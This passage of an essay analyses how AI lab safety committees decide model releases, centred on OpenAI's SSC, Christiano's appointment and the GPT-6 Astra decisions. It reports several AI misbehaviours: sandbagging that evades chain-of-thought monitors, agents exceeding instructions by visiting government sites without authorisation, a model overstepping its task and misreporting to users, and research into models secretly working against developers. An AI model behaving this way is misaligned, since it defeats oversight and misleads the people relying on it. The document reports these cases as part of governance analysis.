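To find out whether new members had made releases safer, outsiders would need a list of every model management considered releasing, including those it dropped and those it released without a vote. When Christiano joined the board, he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results it can verify. Such a list would help with that, but OpenAI doesn't publish one.

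### Seats that members can lose

Most of the voting models treat membership as fixed, but a real member who keeps blocking releases may lose her seat, which can weaken the effect of making her accountable.

Take the accountable member from the earlier example, whose bar for release was 90 percent because she gains 1 from releasing a safe model and loses 9, including her personal penalty, from releasing a dangerous one. Suppose she also thinks that each refusal carries a 30 percent chance of losing a seat that is worth 10 to her. Refusing then costs her 3 on average. If q is the probability that the model is safe, she votes yes when

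q − 9(1 − q) > −3,

so her bar falls to 60 percent. That is below the 80 percent bar of an ordinary member whose seat is secure. It is still far above that of an ordinary member who faces the same threat, whose bar would be only 20 percent. Accountability makes a big difference between those two, but a company that adds accountable members while making refusals dangerous for everyone could still end up with a less cautious committee.

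Members of OpenAI's SAG probably have the least secure positions, since they work for the people they advise. The company's directors depend mostly on each other because the boards overlap. Anthropic's Trust could protect a director who angered management by refusing a release. The founders could still influence who joins the board, and Anthropic plans to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, according to KSL. Once most of the founders have left and their special voting power has ended, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which should make it harder to replace a majority at once.

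Sharma (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release remains after the company misses a revenue target. The same test applies to a safety-accountable member. Refusing a release is much easier when the company can afford it, so her votes in good years may be a poor guide to how she would vote if her seat were at risk.

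### Delays, limits and added safeguards

A member who has doubts about releasing a model usually has options besides approving or refusing the release. Kolter told O'Brien that the SSC can request a delay until certain safeguards are in place. A lab can also limit who gets access or switch off dangerous features.

With such options, accountable members can affect the outcome well before they hold a majority. Suppose five members want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 more weeks of testing, and each prefers a delay closer to her own choice. Majority voting then settles on the middle choice, 2 weeks. If an accountable member who wants 8 weeks replaces the one who wants none, the middle choice becomes 3 weeks. If another such member also replaces the one who wants 1 week, it becomes 4, and if a third then replaces the one who wants 2, it becomes 8. In a yes-or-no vote among predictable members, the first two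 replacements might not have changed the result.

An outsider who counted refusals would miss all of this, because the committee releases the model in every case. The length of delays and the strictness of conditions would be better measures, although a shortage of computers or an unfinished product can also cause delays.

Allowing restricted releases as a compromise can also make a cautious committee's decisions less safe overall. Suppose it faces ten doubtful models, each with a 10 percent chance of causing serious harm after a full release and a 3 percent chance after a restricted one. If the committee can only approve or refuse, it might approve two and refuse eight, with 0.2 serious harms expected. If it can impose restrictions, its members might agree to release all ten that way, with 0.3 expected. The total rises because the committee releases five times as many models, even though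 each release is much safer. The extra releases could still be worthwhile if they do enough good.

### What outside evaluators could tell the committee

Several of these problems would be less severe if members had a source of information that management didn't control. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The voluntary White House accord signed that month also includes outside audits.

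On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that study AI safety: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see training data, source code, unfinished versions of models and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that they have less access than Altman promised.

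In the earlier example of a chief executive who can stay silent, an unbriefed committee with five accountable members blocked 10 percent of releases, while a briefed committee with two blocked 16 percent. Suppose that evaluators may discover the missing facts and tell the committee enough to justify a block, but not enough to replace the briefing as a basis for advice. If the chance of this is 20 percent, the unbriefed committee with five accountable members blocks 16 percent, the same as the briefed committee with two. Above 50 percent, the chief executive gains too little by staying silent, because the committee will probably find out anyway. He then briefs all five members, and they block 40 percent.

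In this example, evaluators make a larger accountable share helpful instead of harmful, but only if their findings reach the committee. If they report only to management, the chief executive can withhold their findings as easily as his own. Publishing the findings would let the committee see them anyway, and Apollo plans to publish two reports after a team of six has spent four months at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information in writing or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

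The timing and subject of these assessments limit their use for release decisions. They focus at first on how OpenAI's models behave during training and internal use. For example, Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice this behavior. An SSC member could use the findings to judge later releases, but not a release that happened before the report arrived.

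Unlike an evaluator, an auditor would check whether OpenAI followed its own procedures. The auditor might miss a fault in a model but notice that five releases had never gone to the committee. That finding would distinguish the two responses in the agenda example, which can't be told apart from the votes alone.

Outside reports could also make members more accountable. The SSC keeps its proceedings confidential, so a member who approves a dangerous model can say afterwards that the evidence looked good. That defence would fail if an evaluator had warned the committee and later published the warning. But members might come to rely on the evaluators, as ordinary members might rely on an accountable colleague. If they all trusted the same report, none of them would notice a problem that the evaluators had missed.

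## What release decisions at AI labs show

No AI lab appears to have published a vote count or a recorded dissent on the release of a model, so outsiders know about particular decisions only from company announcements and the press. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Christiano joined the SSC on 9 September, and on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The details give very little support to the conclusion that a worried new member made the committee stricter, although the timing suggests it.

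### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In early August, OpenAI's tests of Astra showed large gains in coding and hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

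On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). It wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and that its safeguards were now good enough for a release. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations, and planned to give paying ChatGPT users access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

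Some of the evidence clearly favoured release. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

Other evidence was more worrying. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI told models to answer questions badly on purpose and to hide this. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11 percent of Astra's. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra before its release, but couldn't finish checking how well monitors work when the model carries out long tasks. OpenAI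 acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could evade chain-of-thought monitoring when told to, but added that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

Committee members with different standards for release could easily have disagreed about this evidence. Nobody outside the company knows whether they did, or whether they voted. In its August and September announcements about Astra, OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and never mentioned the SSC. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian news report, wrote that the committee has the final say over releases such as Astra's. He didn't report that it had voted on Astra or cleared it, and it could have had that authority without using it.

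The US government may also have influenced the decision. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, officials reviewed the model before its release under a voluntary arrangement that can give them access for up to 30 days. The White House hasn't published the terms, so it isn't clear what would have happened if they had objected.

Whoever made the decision, OpenAI delayed Astra and limited its use before Christiano joined, so the company was already willing to hold back a valuable model.

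### What Christiano hoped to do

In his statement on joining, Christiano wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He added that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

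He gave two main reasons for his worry. AI systems may soon do AI research without human help, which could speed up progress enormously. He thinks this could happen within several months or take several years. Companies also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He wants developers to improve their safeguards, slow down when necessary, and share evidence about the risks.

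Both dangers can arise inside a company before it releases anything, so Christiano might have more influence on training and internal use than on releases. Someone who looked only at release decisions would miss that influence. OpenAI's assessment of Astra was also fairly reassuring in the area that worries him most. The company judged that the model didn't reach even "High", the level below Critical, for improving AI systems.

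Christiano also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other SSC members took these issues. This is weak evidence, because a new member would be unlikely to say otherwise in public. But if his colleagues were already strict, adding him would change the committee's votes less than his own views suggest.

He has no vote on OpenAI's company board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. He remains an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. The OpenAI Foundation said that in that job he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so he presumably can't share the government's latest test results with the SSC.

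### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it was holding off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, after the Wall Street Journal reported the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and for telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Jain also said the model was less likely than earlier ones to give up when a task became difficult, but that a more persistent agent may also be more likely to take unauthorised actions.

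CBS News reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont of the Associated Press instead described a delay and reported that the concerns came from OpenAI's researchers. Neither account mentions the SSC, a board or a vote.

The SSC may have had a part in the decision even though Jain explained it, since companies often have staff explain what directors decided. The committee may have blocked the release, or management may have dropped the model before the committee saw it, either because of the researchers' concerns or because management expected Christiano to object. Jain could have made the same statement in each case.

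### Why the new member can't get the credit

The two decisions were about different models, so OpenAI could have applied the same standard to both. Suppose it releases a model only if the model oversteps its task in less than 2 percent of tests. If Astra overstepped in 1 percent and GPT-6.1 Astra in 3 percent, OpenAI would release the first and hold back the second, whoever sat on the committee. These figures are invented, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the real ones for GPT-6.1 Astra.

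If OpenAI's standards did rise, they began to rise before Christiano arrived. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

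Even the specific standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet predated Christiano's appointment. OpenAI had tested whether Astra stayed within its authorised scope and included the results in its case for releasing the model. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, Jain told reporters on a 1 September call that models should "know your bounds".

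More incidents came to light after he joined. In the week before the decision, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by visiting government websites without authorisation, and it paused the training of its most advanced models. After that, OpenAI would have had trouble defending the release of a model with a similar fault, even without a new director.

The appointment and the decision may also share a cause. If the attack on Hugging Face made OpenAI's leaders more worried about safety, they would have been more likely both to appoint a well-known critic and to hold back a model they had doubts about. The same problem affects studies of banks that appoint strong risk officers.

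A rough calculation shows that OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence that Christiano made the SSC stricter. Suppose it is equally likely at first that he made it stricter and that he made no difference. If a stricter committee would hold back a model like this 90 percent of the time and the old committee 80 percent of the time, the decision raises the probability that he made a difference from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If the old committee would have held it back just 30 percent of the time, the probability rises to 75 percent. The first case seems closer to the truth, given what OpenAI said and did before he joined. If management dropped the model for its own reasons before the committee saw it, the decision is not evidence about his effect.

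OpenAI also continued to release other models and products. It added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card on 22 September. On 29 September, the day after it confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, it added "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and the announcement of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, and links to an announcement of GPT-6.1 Sol. If the one refusal is evidence of a stricter committee, these releases are evidence against it, but they are weak evidence too, because the models may have been safer or may never have reached the SSC.

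### November 2023: a majority that couldn't enforce its decision

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. The four were the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. A law firm that investigated for the next board concluded that they had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The case therefore provides little evidence about how cautious safety-accountable directors are, but it does show that a board majority's decision can be reversed, since Altman was reinstated within days.

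The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. But more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Within five days, OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and only D'Angelo stayed.

Directors who care about safety may be especially vulnerable to a threat like this. Suppose a director values a dismissal at 10 if the company survives, at −40 if the staff leave and it collapses, and values backing down at 0. Holding out makes sense only if the chance of collapse is below 20 percent. If she also believes that the departing staff would build the same models at a company where she has no authority, and therefore values the collapse at −90, holding out makes sense only if the chance is below 10 percent.

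A refusal to release one model is probably easier to enforce than the removal of a leader. Employees have less reason to resign over a delayed product than over the loss of a leader they support, and the model stays unreleased unless somebody acts. But a committee that refused several important releases could threaten the value of employees' shares, and might then face a similar revolt. Even a majority of safety-accountable members wouldn't protect the committee if the company can't function without the people who oppose its decision.

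### Restrictions at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google have also limited access to models with strong hacking abilities. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic offers its most capable version through a programme called Glasswing, and Google gives selected security workers access to a model called Flash Cyber. Neither company appears to have said which body made the decision or whether anyone voted.

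Still, three companies with very different boards chose similar restrictions, which is weak evidence that the models' abilities mattered more than who sat on the boards. One company may have copied another, since AI labs follow each other's announcements closely, and they also answer to many of the same governments and customers. For these reasons, the analyst firm Futurum Group seems to go too far in describing the companies as having reached their conclusions independently.

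### The missing votes

In 2024, OpenAI wrote that the SSC and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model. It didn't say whether they had voted or whether anyone had asked for changes. In the same announcement, OpenAI turned the SSC into a committee of outside directors, so it isn't clear which members took part in the review. According to Fortune, Kolter later declined to tell a reporter whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required extra safeguards, because its proceedings are confidential.

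| Decision | Who decided | Main evidence given | Is a vote public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes Altman, November 2023 | Four of six directors | Loss of trust in Altman | The four names are known |
| OpenAI releases o1, September 2024 | Not public; SSC and full board reviewed the safety assessment | Safety assessment | No |
| OpenAI delays and then releases GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Not public | Tests of hacking ability, behaviour and safeguards | No |
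| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not public; head of safety systems explained it | Overstepping its task; poor reports to users | No |
| Anthropic and Google restrict models with strong hacking abilities | Not public | Hacking ability | No |

The only decision with a known majority wasn't about a release. A list of final votes on releases would help but wouldn't be enough to measure Christiano's effect. If the SSC had voted unanimously to block GPT-6.1 Astra, an outsider couldn't tell from the vote whether Christiano had persuaded the others or they had already wanted to block it.

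Researchers could tell these cases apart only if each member wrote down a judgement before hearing from the others. If Christiano's four colleagues had all written that they would refuse the release, he would have made no difference to the outcome, unless they refused because they expected him to object. If three of them had favoured it and then changed their minds in the meeting, he might have made a large difference, and the minutes could show which arguments persuaded them. The record would also need to include when management proposed the release, what evidence the members received, and any models that management had already dropped.

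Waiting for more releases would take far too long. In the first committee example, detecting the effect of one accountable member from approvals and refusals alone would require about 660 decisions. OpenAI announced or documented at least six models and products in the two months after Christiano joined, and held back one. Even if all seven went to the SSC, that would be about 40 decisions a year, so 660 would take more than 16 years. The committee's members and the models would change many times before then.

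The SSC could learn more from each decision by using a lottery, as Italy did for its academic committees. For example, it could draw two members at random to study each proposed release and write the first assessment. If the committee imposed more safeguards when the draw included a safety-accountable member, the choice of models or a change of mood at the company would be unlikely to explain the difference. This would measure only the effect of who studies the evidence first, not the full effect of having such a member on the committee. It also wouldn't separate the effect of accountability from that of expertise, unless some members had similar knowledge but were less accountable for safety.

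Publishing individual votes immediately could change how members vote, as the models of reputation and blame predict. The US Federal Reserve limits a similar problem by waiting about five years before it publishes full transcripts of its meetings on interest rates. With the same delay at an AI lab, a dangerous model could do its damage well before anyone read the transcript. An outside auditor could instead read the SSC's records straight away and publish anonymous figures on how often members disagreed, how often they asked for delays or safeguards, and how often management accepted those requests.
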